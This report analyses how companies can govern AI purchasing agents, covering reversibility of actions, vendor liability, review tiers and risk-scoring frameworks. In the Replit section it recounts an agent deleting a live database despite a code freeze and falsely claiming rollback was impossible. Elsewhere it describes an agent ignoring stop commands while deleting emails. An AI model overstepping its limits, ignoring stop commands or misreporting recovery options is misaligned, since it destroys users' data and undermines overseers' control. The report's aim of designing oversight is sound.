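If a company uses software to check 1,000 contracts for renewal clauses, and 50 contracts have one, software that never reported a clause would still be 95 percent accurate. Suppose the software finds 45 of the clauses and wrongly reports 30 others, so its precision is 60 percent. The low precision is a fairly small problem, because if a lawyer needs 15 minutes to dismiss each false report, all 30 take seven and a half hours. The five missed clauses could each commit the company to another year of payments, and nobody would look at those contracts because the software has marked them as safe. At $60,000 a year each, they would cost $300,000.

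Recall therefore matters most, and the company has to measure it separately for each type of clause. A renewal clause under its own heading is easier to find than an exclusivity promise in the conditions of a discount. For a fair test, lawyers mark the clauses in a sample of the company's own contracts without seeing the software's answers. Two lawyers should mark each contract and resolve any disagreements, because people miss clauses too. Rare clauses need a larger sample, since software that finds all five exclusivity promises in a small sample could still miss many of the next 50.

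The software is less likely to miss every unusual term in a contract when there are several. Supplier A's offer departs from the approved positions on minimum purchase, exclusivity and cancellation, and finding any one of these would send it to a lawyer. If the software missed 10 percent of each type independently, it would miss all three in only 1 of 1,000 such offers. But the misses may not be independent, since the software would miss all three terms if they were in an attachment it never opened.

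A lawyer who read all 925 contracts without a reported renewal clause would find one missed clause for every 185 contracts. That is probably too much reading. The company could limit legal review to contracts for critical items or large commitments, and accept the rest without one.

### Recovering the loss from the vendor

If the agent accepts terms that the company would have refused, the company may try to recover its loss from the agent's vendor. The vendor's liability is probably capped, often at 100 percent of annual fees, according to a British legal article on Mondaq. If the controller company paid $30,000 a year for its agent, that cap would limit its recovery to $30,000 of the $72,000 cancellation charge.

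The cap matters only if the vendor has broken its contract, which is difficult to prove. English law implies a promise of reasonable care and skill into a contract for services, and vendors often replace this with a promise to follow good industry practice. Both promises concern how the vendor built and maintained the agent, so a vendor that tested its software properly may owe nothing when a decision is wrong. The customer must also show that the vendor's failure caused the decision, which is difficult because the software may not behave the same way twice. Foley adds that the cause could be the model, the data, the configuration or a lack of oversight, which may involve several firms.

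Some contracts also make the customer responsible for having people check the agent's actions. This can be reasonable for software that regularly hands decisions back to a person, but it is less convincing when the vendor has marketed the agent as able to work alone. According to the British article, it is unclear how courts would treat such a term. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

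Vendors refuse this risk partly because many build their agents on another company's model, which they buy on standard terms and can't fully inspect. The developer may change or withdraw the model at short notice. If the vendor promised to pay for the model's mistakes, it would have no matching claim against the developer, according to a Mondaq article on these contracts. A fee of $30,000 a year is also too small for a vendor to cover losses at every customer's factory.

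Buyers reply that the vendor chose the model, built a product around it and charges for the combination. The customer has no contract with the model's developer and would have even less chance of recovering anything from it. Buyers also point out that software companies once made the same argument about cloud providers and later accepted much of that risk. The comparison only partly supports them, because a cloud failure mostly made a service unavailable and vendors could prepare backups, while a changed model can leave the service running but making different decisions.

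A vendor is more likely to guarantee that its agent will stay within agreed limits than to guarantee that every decision will be right. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends a schedule that lists what the agent may do, which systems it may use and when a person must approve its actions. The article advises vendors, who want the schedule because it limits their responsibility. A customer can also benefit, because if the agent breaks a written limit, the customer doesn't have to prove that the decision was unreasonable. Customers can also ask for notice of model changes, the right to reduce the agent's authority while they test a new model, and a higher liability cap.

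A customer facing a low cap may argue that the vendor was grossly negligent, which can allow recovery above the cap. Mayer Brown expects customers to make this argument in cases like that of the agent that bought one chair 1,000 times. The argument would be hard to make about the controller order. The agent had permission to place orders up to $25,000 and placed one for $20,000, so it did what the company had configured it to do. If the schedule had also barred minimum purchases and exclusive deals, the company would have had a claim for breach, but the cap would still have applied.

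## Reversibility and the cost of undoing an action

If the agent accepts supplier A's offer by mistake, the company loses nothing if someone cancels within 48 hours. After that, cancelling costs $72,000, and the company may recover little of it from the agent's vendor. Any rating of reversibility therefore needs to include the deadline for undoing the action and the cost of undoing it later.

### Restoring, compensating and what remains

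Restoration returns things to their earlier state, such as when a clerk retrieves an earlier version of a file. Compensation leaves the original action in place and offsets its effect, for example with a refund or a credit note, which reduces what a customer owes. Some effects remain either way. If the agent tells supplier B what price supplier A offered, B will still know that price after any refund. A supplier that loses the company's orders may sell its production capacity to someone else.

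*Revisable by Design* (2026) traces its classification of agents' actions to the 1987 "saga" pattern from database design, in which each step of a long job has a matching action that compensates for it. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order. An agent that had booked a truck and then ordered controllers would cancel the order first, then the truck. *Revisable by Design* treats an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if its cost is prohibitive. A company with $50,000 in the bank could therefore regard the controller agreement as irreversible after 48 hours.

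Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- The company has a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever took the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Cancelling the controller agreement within 48 hours fails the last condition. The company owes nothing, but supplier A now knows that a discount of about 6 percent was enough to win all the business. That may weaken the company's position in the next negotiation.

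These conditions are hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi gave draft ratings to 536 software tools for agents, on a five-level scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help. His ratings matched the drafts for 75 tools and were less favourable for 67, partly because of different assumptions about who could see a change and who could reverse it. A company that rates its own actions should record those assumptions with each rating.

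### Six actions compared

The table compares six common actions. Deadlines and fees vary between banks, card networks and software products, so a company has to take the figures from its own contracts and settings.

| Action | Means of undoing it | Time allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft order | Edit or delete it | Until someone sends it | A few minutes of work |
| Database change with rollback | Cancel the change or restore saved values | Until the database makes the change permanent, or for as long as the saved copy exists | Staff time, plus any later work that the restoration erases |
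| Card payment | Ask the seller for a refund or dispute the charge | Depends on the seller's terms and the card network's rules | Staff time, possible fees and a wait for the money |
| Wire transfer | Ask the bank to stop or recall it | Best before the bank sends it; afterwards the recipient may have to agree | Possible fees, and up to the full amount |
| Sent email | Send a correction or, in some systems, withdraw the message | Withdrawal may work only before someone reads it | Whatever follows from what the recipient learned |
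| Deleted record without a backup | Rebuild it from invoices, emails or a supplier's copy | No fixed deadline, but those sources may disappear | Staff time, and any information that exists nowhere else |

Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting did not come back in any of the three. Because the result depends on the browser and the editor, an agent's control system can't rate "close the tab" correctly from the command's name alone.

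The word "rollback" can also mislead, because in a database it cancels only changes that the system hasn't yet made permanent. One tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested made each change permanent before reporting back to the agent, so a later rollback command had nothing to cancel. They could still restore the old value by saving it before the change and writing it back.

Restoring a saved copy can erase work people have done since it was saved. In another test, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file removed both changes in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the latest version removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the second writer had changed the same line, this method stopped and left the decision to a person. These tests were small and deliberately chosen,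 so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

If an agent enters a wrong price in the purchasing records on Monday and staff record 300 deliveries on Tuesday, restoring Monday morning's backup would correct the price but erase the delivery records. The longer staff keep working before the backup is restored, the more records they would have to re-enter.

Payments and messages are harder to undo because they affect people outside the company. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, finds that rollback is the rarest capability in these systems, and that even fewer can undo outside effects such as payments. A company therefore shouldn't assume that an agent able to place an order can also cancel it.

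### The time to notice and the time to undo

Whether a company can correct a mistake in time depends on a simple test:

time to notice + time to undo < time allowed

Suppose a manager checks the agent's new agreements every 24 hours and needs up to four hours to review and cancel a mistaken one. The manager will then cancel it within 28 hours of the agent making it, inside supplier A's 48-hour limit for free cancellation. If the manager checks monthly instead, an agreement made at a random time has about a 6 percent chance of being recent enough to cancel for free. Otherwise, cancelling costs $72,000.

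The company should use the longest possible gap between checks, including weekends. If the manager checks at 9 a.m. on working days, nobody will see an order placed at 9.30 on Friday morning until Monday, 71.5 hours later. The daily check then fails the test, because supplier A allows only 48 hours. The company could add a weekend check, ask supplier A for two working days instead of 48 hours, or stop the agent from accepting such offers on Fridays.

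A manager can also look at an order and miss what is wrong with it, so their report has to show the minimum purchase, the loss of the other suppliers and the hour when free cancellation ends.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) calculate the chance of recovery by multiplying the chance of detecting the harm in time by the chance of repairing it once detected. If the manager recognises 90 percent of bad agreements in time and can cancel 95 percent of those, the company escapes the charge in 85.5 percent of cases. Averaged over all bad agreements, the remaining 14.5 percent would cost the company $10,440 per agreement. A cyberattack can lower both chances at once, because an attacker may hide the records and act before anyone can respond. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the chance of recovery falls from 85 to 25 percent during an attack, though they chose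 these figures for illustration.

The time to undo an action includes the time it takes to stop the agent. Huang describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her emails in bulk. She noticed and sent several stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she shut down the program by hand. A company should therefore test its means of stopping an agent before it relies on quick detection.

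Finding everything that went wrong also takes time. If an agent used an incorrect stock figure for a week, someone has to identify every order based on it. *Always-On Agents* points out that this is possible only if the system recorded, at the time of each action, which information the agent used. Without that record, the company may cancel one bad order and miss 20 others.

### When a check afterwards can replace approval

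A company can check an action soon afterwards instead of approving it beforehand if the action passes the time test on the worst day of the week, undoing it costs little, and no serious effect remains. The agent doesn't have to wait for a person, and a manager can read the day's agreements in one sitting. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a stricter rule, that an agent may act first and notify someone afterwards only if the original state can be restored exactly.

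By the looser standard, the agent could send the controller agreement before review if the company checked every day, including weekends. However, the agent might also tell suppliers B and C that the company no longer needs them. Supplier C could then give its capacity to another customer within hours, and cancelling the agreement with A wouldn't recover that capacity. The company could let the agent accept A's offer but hold the messages to B and C until a manager has checked the agreement.

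The company's exposure also grows with the number of actions the agent takes between checks. If the manager is ill and misses the deadline, an agent that accepts 50 agreements a day exposes the company to 50 possible charges, compared with one for an agent that accepts a single agreement a day. The company can keep the total within what it can afford by limiting how many unchecked agreements are open at once.

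If an action fails the test, the company can check more often, negotiate a longer cancellation period or require approval first. It can also delay the action, which has some value even when the agent has made no mistake.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines when to develop natural land if the development can't be undone. People may later learn that the land was worth more in its natural state. Preserved land can still be developed, so waiting for better information has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD explains that this value requires uncertainty, an irreversible commitment and a chance to learn more.

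The controller company faces a smaller version of this decision. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that demand for its products holds up and it gains the $14,400 discount, and a 10 percent chance that demand falls and it has to cancel, at a cost of $72,000.

| Choice | Demand holds (90%) | Demand falls (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now | Gain $14,400 | Pay $72,000 | $5,760 |
| Wait until demand is clear | Gain $14,400 | Pay nothing | $12,960, less the cost of delay |

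Committing now has an expected value of 0.9 × $14,400 − 0.1 × $72,000 = $5,760, so an agent allowed to accept any agreement with a positive expected value could go ahead. But waiting is worth up to $7,200 more, which is the 10 percent chance of cancelling multiplied by the $72,000 charge, and it would add nothing if cancelling were always free.

If each month of waiting loses a month's discount, waiting costs an average of $1,080 a month, and the company could wait six months and still do better than by committing now. Supplier A might also withdraw the offer. If that were the only cost of waiting, waiting would still be better unless the chance of withdrawal was above about 56 percent. The company could also ask A to extend the free cancellation period until demand is clear. On these figures, the extension would be worth up to $7,200, because the company could take the discount at once and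 still avoid the charge.

Waiting helps only if the company learns something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the decision. News about demand fits that assumption, but the company would have to order from supplier A to find out whether it can deliver larger quantities on time. In that case, the company would learn more from a small trial order than from waiting.

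This example leaves out the risk that supplier A fails. The earlier estimate put the expected loss from that risk at $40,000 a year, so if the company holds no extra stock, it should refuse the offer even after it learns that demand will hold.

### Twelve classes of action

A company with hundreds of types of action can't assess each one from scratch. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes 12 classes of action for banks and similar firms. Hsu is a former head of the agency that supervises US national banks.

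| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Read or retrieve | Query transactions, search policies | Not applicable |
| A2. Analyse or compute | Score, simulate | Not applicable |
| A3. Draft for a person | Emails, memos, code | Fully reversible |
| A4. Recommend or route | Escalations, priorities | Fully reversible |
| A5. Write internally | Case notes, tickets | Reversible |
| A6. Submit or commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
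| A7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8. Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
| A9. Move funds | Release a wire, execute a payment | Irreversible |
| A10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity, submit returns | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy software | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
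| A12. Delegate or create agents | Give credentials to another agent | Amplifying |

The last two classes make further harm possible. An administrator can withdraw a wrongly granted permission in seconds but can't undo what someone did with it in the meantime. An agent that creates other agents can also spread a mistake to them before anyone notices it.

A company lists the classes each agent may and may not use. The list also has to cover agents that work together. One agent might only read supplier data, another might prepare a payment and a third might submit it. Together they can move money, so Hsu and colleagues also assess the combined system.

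The classes are a useful starting point, but they don't include deadlines or costs. Class A9 groups wires with other payments, although a buyer can often dispute a card charge. The controller agreement resembles a trade within a cancellation window for its first 48 hours, and no class clearly fits it after that. Hsu and colleagues separately record whether an agent's actions are reversible "without a heavy penalty". A purchasing department could make that record more precise by adding when the penalty begins and how much it is.

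The "not applicable" rating for reading data can mislead because Hsu and colleagues leave data leaks outside their classification. An agent that reads a confidential price list can disclose it in its next email. To address this risk, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any outgoing message as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the recipient is on an approved list.

### The argument for prevention

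Nagaraj and Lee argue that a company has to prevent any action that could cause irreversible harm above the level it accepts, because detection and repair can't be enough. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but their paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

Their model has three kinds of control. Review includes having a person check what the agent does, reversibility includes rollback, and prevention makes an action impossible for the agent. They measure risk by the average loss in the worst cases, which is the conditional value at risk used earlier for the controller order. If review and reversibility removed every ordinary loss, the average would still be at least

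*L* × *p* ÷ *a*

where *L* is the smallest loss from a catastrophic action, *p* is the chance of one and *a* is the share of worst cases in the average. The formula applies when *p* is no larger than *a*; otherwise the minimum is simply *L*.

In one example, a catastrophic action costs at least $50,000 and has a 0.59 percent chance of happening under the worst attack considered. The company judges risk by the average loss in the worst 1 percent of cases. Catastrophes make up about 59 percent of those cases, so the average loss is at least about $29,700. The company accepts an average of only $2,500, and more review or better backups can't bring the loss down to that limit.

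The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that review can never stop the catastrophic action, since a control can't reduce a loss it can't affect. That assumption is reasonable when review happens after a wire has gone out, but much less reasonable when a person has to approve the wire first.

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and call the result "not a universal law". If review stops a share *q* of catastrophic actions, the minimum falls to (1 − *q*) times its original value. A reviewer who stopped 90 percent would lower the minimum from $29,700 to about $2,970, still slightly above the accepted level. But catastrophes in their simulation usually cost more than $50,000, with an average loss of about $148,000. At that average, review would have to stop about 98.3 percent of them to reach the accepted level. These figures are illustrative, but they show how accurate a reviewer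 has to be when the actions they miss can't be undone.

In another of their simulations, review could block catastrophic actions, but about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions still ended in one. At a million sessions a year, that would be about 660 irreversible losses.

Prevention, as Nagaraj and Lee use the term, includes sending an irreversible action through a separate system that the agent doesn't control and that requires its own authorisation. A finance manager who releases each wire in the bank's own portal would therefore be part of prevention. The argument supports requiring human approval for irreversible actions, provided the agent can't bypass it, rather than relying on checks afterwards.

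In the controller case, the result depends on how often the manager checks. With a monthly check, the manager almost always finds the agreement too late to cancel, so the assumption roughly holds. Using the earlier odds of one late cancellation in 100 agreements, the average loss in the worst 5 percent is at least $72,000 × 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = $14,400, which matches the discount only by coincidence. A company that limits this average to $10,000 would have to stop the agent from agreeing to minimum purchases. With a reliable daily check, the manager can cancel in time and the argument no longer applies.

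### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was testing an AI coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze that was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He later wrote that "the rollback did work". He told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. Fortune reports that he thought the agent might have made up the answer or not known the recovery options.

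The Stack found that Replit's own introductory guide described a rollback that covered database changes, so the correct answer was available. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, but it also repeats the claim that nobody could roll back the changes.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given them up. Waiting would also have meant losing more work, because a rollback, according to the guide, discards everything done after the chosen checkpoint. A company should keep its recovery instructions where staff can find them without asking the agent, and practise using them before an emergency.

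The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to delete the data. Masad said Replit would improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit also began automatically separating test databases from live ones. In Nagaraj and Lee's terms, this separation is prevention, because an agent that can reach only the test database can't delete live records.

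## How published frameworks turn ratings into review tiers

Replit could keep its agent away from live databases, but a purchasing agent has to deal with real suppliers to do its job. A company that uses one therefore has to decide how much human review each action needs, based on what it knows about the action. Most published frameworks do this by sorting actions or agents into review tiers, and everything in a tier gets the same treatment.

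### Tiers for single actions

The simplest scheme comes from Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility.

| Tier | Actions | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk and reversible | The agent acts alone |
| Notify | Medium risk | The agent acts and an operator hears about it |
| Approve | High risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person's approval |

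The company's staff assign the tiers in advance, and software checks each action against them before the agent can carry it out. AWS doesn't define low, medium or high risk. If the staff in the controller case judge impact by price, a $20,000 order with 48 hours of free cancellation is low risk and reversible, so the agent can place it without approval. The same order needs approval if they count the 50 days of production the company could lose from a failure at supplier A.

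AWS's security guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, uses different tiers from the reliability guidance. It lets an agent read data without review, requires one reviewer for a low-risk change, and requires stricter approval for higher-risk operations, which include all financial transactions. An agent could reorder printer paper without review under the reliability guidance but would need approval under the security guidance, so a company that uses both has to decide which one applies to purchases.

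Under the security guidance, the final classification also has to come from fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same supplier emails as the agent could be misled by text designed to make a dangerous action look harmless. A reviewer can approve a routine operation once and allow later ones without another review, but AWS advises tying that approval to a specific command, set of values or resource. Approval for "orders to supplier A below $25,000" would be too broad, because it would cover a first order that commits the company to a year's minimum purchase.

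In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe software that first blocks any action on a "deny" list, then approves any remaining action on an "allow" list, and sends everything else to a person. A ban on paying unapproved bank accounts would therefore hold even if another rule allowed all payments under $500. The company writes the lists using reversibility and impact, the same two factors AWS uses, but Huang and Zhou don't specify a scale for rating either factor.

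The advantage of this sequence is that a person sees any action the company didn't anticipate, unless a broad "allow" rule covers it. A rule that allows every order below $25,000 would let the controller order through without review, but a person would still see it if the rule allowed only orders with no minimum purchase.

Singapore's framework covers both whole agents and single actions. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and the digital regulator, IMDA, has since revised it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises a company to rate each intended use of an agent by likelihood and impact before deployment. It lists five factors for likelihood and five for impact but gives no scores or formula. The company then chooses which actions need approval, including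 high-stakes, irreversible and unusual ones.

IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions, but elsewhere it describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount. Its category of unusual actions, such as taking a delivery route twice as long as the median, may be more useful for purchasing. A company could apply the same idea to supplier shares and stop the first order that would give one supplier all the business.

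One of IMDA's case studies describes tiers in daily use at Dayos, an automation company. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review the request.

| Share of requests | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent acts, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
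| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to live software | The agent may not act |

Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, while Hsu and colleagues, who sort actions into twelve classes, rate changes to access as irreversible. Dayos can withdraw the access, but an audit days later would be too late to prevent a data leak.

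### Tiers for agents and processes

Other frameworks rate an agent once, before the company deploys it. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, blast radius, reversibility and data sensitivity. The company's risk officers or developers can enter the scores. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, which may require outside validation, continuous monitoring and board approval.

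ARC also averages the scores, but as written, the average never changes the tier. It is meant to separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, but an agent reaches the lowest tier only if every score is 1, which makes the average 1, and any score of 2 moves it to the middle tier.

Liu and colleagues tried the method on typical examples of seven kinds of agent. It put four in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. Purchasing and payment agents were in the middle tier, partly because they scored 1 for their authority to act. The scoring guide reserves that score for agents that only read or advise and gives a 3 for "full transaction execution authority", so an agent that places orders unaided would seem to belong in the top tier. However, its tier would then be the same whether it bought paper or motor controllers.

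Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, use a formula for agents in financial firms:

*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

The impact score *I* runs from 1 to 10 and reflects the greatest financial or operational harm the agent could do. The head of the business line sets it, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. The autonomy score *A* runs from 1 to 5. The tool score *T* adds 5 points for each tool that makes irreversible changes and 0.5 for each that reads internal data, up to a maximum of 20. The highest possible result is 38. Agents with 28.5 or more go in the top tier, and those below 15.2 go in the lowest.

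The limit on *T* prevents a long list of harmless tools from raising an agent's tier. An agent with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1 scores 9.2, well inside the lowest tier.

Multiplying impact by autonomy can also put an agent with the maximum impact in the lowest tier. An agent with an impact of 10, an autonomy of 2 and one tool that makes irreversible changes scores 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14, which falls in that tier. The lowest tier requires only checks of the agent's outputs, while agents in the top tier also face simulated attacks and tests of the values they send to their tools. An autonomy of 2 means that the agent's actions go ahead unless a person steps in before a deadline. The score is low because a person can step in, but the action still goes ahead if that person misses the deadline.

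The controller company's result would depend mostly on who scored the impact. With an autonomy of 4 and one irreversible tool, its purchasing agent gets 6.8 if the scorer looks at the price and rates the impact 2. It gets 21.2, which is in the middle tier, if the scorer considers the production line and rates the impact 8. In both cases, the tier determines how thoroughly the company tests the agent but doesn't require anyone to read supplier A's offer.

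Basware (2026), which sells invoice software, proposes levels of authority for its own product, each covering a whole process such as checking invoices. At the adviser level, the software recommends and a person decides. At the collaborator level, it acts within agreed limits while a person reviews results and exceptions. At the operator level, it runs the process alone within the customer's controls. The customer sets the level for each process and "risk tier", a term that Basware's *Governed Autonomy* does not define.

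Basware's *Transparency isn't enough* describes software that acts when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. The threshold reflects how likely the software is to be right, not the consequences of a mistake. Basware's main example adds a price tolerance. A $480,000 invoice has a unit price 4.3 percent above the contract price, and the customer's settings determine whether the software resolves the difference or passes it to a person. If the higher price applies to the whole invoice, the difference is about $19,800.

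### Which factors the frameworks use

The table compares the six frameworks on the five factors and on scale of impact, meaning how much harm an action could do or how many people and systems it could affect. "Partly" means the framework covers the factor through an example or as part of a broader rating.

| Framework | Financial exposure | Operational criticality | Supplier concentration | Contract terms | Reversibility | Scale of impact |
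|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| IMDA | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Huang and Zhou | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Basware | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No |

Reversibility and scale of impact each appear in five of the six frameworks. None includes supplier concentration or rates contract terms separately. IMDA mentions contracts as a reason an action may be hard to reverse, and Basware's software compares an invoice with the contract price. These six are a small selection, and *Agent-Native Applications*, described earlier, takes contract terms into account.

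Most of these frameworks cover many kinds of agents, including ones that write code or answer customers, which may explain the gap. Software can often detect a file deletion from the command alone, but it needs purchasing records to detect that an order removes the last alternative supplier. Liu and colleagues plan to add procurement risk in a later version. Until frameworks include these factors, a purchasing department has to add them or make sure whoever rates "impact" has seen the supplier shares and the contract.

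### Four ways to combine ratings

Suppose an agent proposes to delete the only copy of some old test certificates. On a scale of 1 to 5, the company rates the deletion 1 for financial exposure, operational criticality, supplier concentration and contract terms, and 5 for reversibility.

The deletion's average is 1.8, which looks safe. An action rated 1, 2, 2, 2 and 2 has the same average, although none of its ratings is extreme. Giving reversibility more weight helps only if the weight is very large. To raise the deletion's average to 3, reversibility would have to count for half of the total. Averages can still help rank actions already waiting for review, because one high rating can't by itself move an action to the front.

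Taking the highest rating gives the deletion a 5. This keeps low ratings from hiding a serious problem, but it sends more actions to the top tier as the company adds factors. If each factor independently had a 10 percent chance of a top rating, 41 percent of actions would reach the top tier with five factors and 72 percent with twelve. Real ratings often rise together, which would lower these shares, but a company that adds factors can still expect more reviews.

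A matrix looks up the result for a pair of ratings. AWS's three tiers fit in a small one:

| Impact | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Autonomous | Approve |
| Medium | Notify | Approve |
| High | Approve | Approve |

The deletion has a low impact but is irreversible, so it needs approval. If the company had used financial exposure and operational criticality as the two axes of the matrix, the deletion would have gone ahead without approval. A matrix with all five factors at five levels each would have 3,125 cells, too many for staff to fill in sensibly, so companies usually have to leave out or merge some factors.

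A gate forces review whenever one condition holds, whatever the other ratings are. The "irreversible" column in AWS's matrix works this way. A gate can also block an action completely, as Huang and Zhou's "deny" list does. Basware's software may never alter a tax number on a compliant invoice, at any level of authority. According to The Paypers' *Basware launches AI agents for autonomous invoice processing*, every action by Basware's agents must pass "autonomy gates" that apply the customer's rules.

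Gates suit supplier concentration and contract terms because a company can write them as facts that software can check. The controller company could require approval if any of these conditions holds:

- The action creates a minimum purchase above $25,000.
- It leaves a production-critical item with one active supplier.
- Free cancellation ends before the next human check.

Supplier A's offer meets all three, and none of them requires anyone to decide whether the risk is "medium". But gates catch only what the company thought to list, so they work best alongside a rule such as Huang and Zhou's, which sends any unclassified type of action to a person.

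### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, criticised matrices that combine likelihood and consequence in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10 percent. It can give very different risks the same rating and even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He found that its rankings can be worse than random when severe events are rare and mild ones common. He also objected that the ratings depend on subjective judgement and that the categories are a poor guide to safety spending.

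For example, a hypothetical purchasing matrix might define a likelihood of 1 to 10 percent as medium, a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 as medium, and any larger loss as high.

| Action | Likelihood of loss | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | $10,000 | Medium, medium | $100 |
| Q | 9% | $95,000 | Medium, medium | $8,550 |
| R | 2% | $110,000 | Medium, high | $2,200 |

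P and Q get the same rating, although Q's expected loss is more than 85 times as large as P's. R gets a higher rating than Q, although its expected loss is only about a quarter of Q's. A company that used the ratings to pick one of the three for review would choose R, but by expected loss it should choose Q.

The matrix ranks R first only because one of its boundaries happens to be at $100,000. A company that could afford to lose $95,000 but not $110,000 might still have a good reason to review R first.

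Numeric scores have the same problem as labels. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula, an impact of 10 with an autonomy of 2 gives the same product as an impact of 4 with an autonomy of 5. Treating the two as equal makes sense only if an impact of 10 is two and a half times as bad as an impact of 4, which can't be inferred from the scores.

The main defence of coarse tiers is that people can apply and audit them. An auditor can pick an order from the records, look up its tier and check that somebody approved it. To audit a rule based on expected loss, the auditor would also have to judge whether the 2 percent was reasonable. Finer ratings also add little when there are only three treatments. If P and Q would both go to the same reviewer, the difference between them affects only which one the reviewer looks at first.

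This defence is weaker when the tiers are defined in vague words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may score the same agent differently. Sufi's ratings of software tools also differed from the drafts about half the time, even though both used the same five levels. Huang and Zhou warn that categories can also be too fine, because someone has to maintain them. A company can keep three tiers and still reduce disagreement by defining each one with amounts, dates and counts that staff can look up.

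### How much testing the frameworks have had

Most of these frameworks are proposals. The two AWS pages describe how to set up tiers and what benefits to expect, but report no results. Liu and colleagues call their scores illustrative and did not assess specific systems. Huang and Zhou applied their design patterns to four cases, in lending, legal review, network operations and hospital triage, but did not measure outcomes. In the network case, the agent fixes minor faults on its own and passes serious ones to a person.

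Narayanan and Nagaraj ran a simulation with 17 invented agents. The formula put four in the top tier, six in the middle and seven in the lowest. When one top-tier agent failed its test, the system blocked exactly the six agents that depended on it, directly or through others, and left the other ten running. The simulation tests how the system contains a failure, but not whether the formula put the right agents in the right tiers, because the researchers assigned the impact and autonomy scores themselves.

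Companies use some tiers in practice. Basware reports about a billion AI actions a year, more than 81 percent of them without human intervention. That figure shows how much automation its customers allow, but it doesn't measure how often the software is right. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, which may have made it more practical, but feedback doesn't test a framework as a trial would. The framework's case studies include the drug company MSD, which uses five levels of agency to decide how much checking an agent needs before deployment.

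Dayos provides the most detail. IMDA reports that Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The agent closes 60 percent of requests without an engineer and proposes fixes for engineers to approve or reject in another 30 percent. The case study does not include the number of requests the agent handled wrongly in the first group or the number of fixes engineers rejected in the second. Dayos may be reviewing too much if engineers almost never reject a fix, but it is reviewing too little if the audits keep finding mistakes that people have already acted on.

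## Calculating when a review is worth its cost

Dayos could find out whether its engineers review too many fixes by comparing the cost of the reviews with the losses they prevent. A purchasing company can make the same comparison before an agent's order goes out. A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

- *p* is the chance that the action is wrong
- *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error
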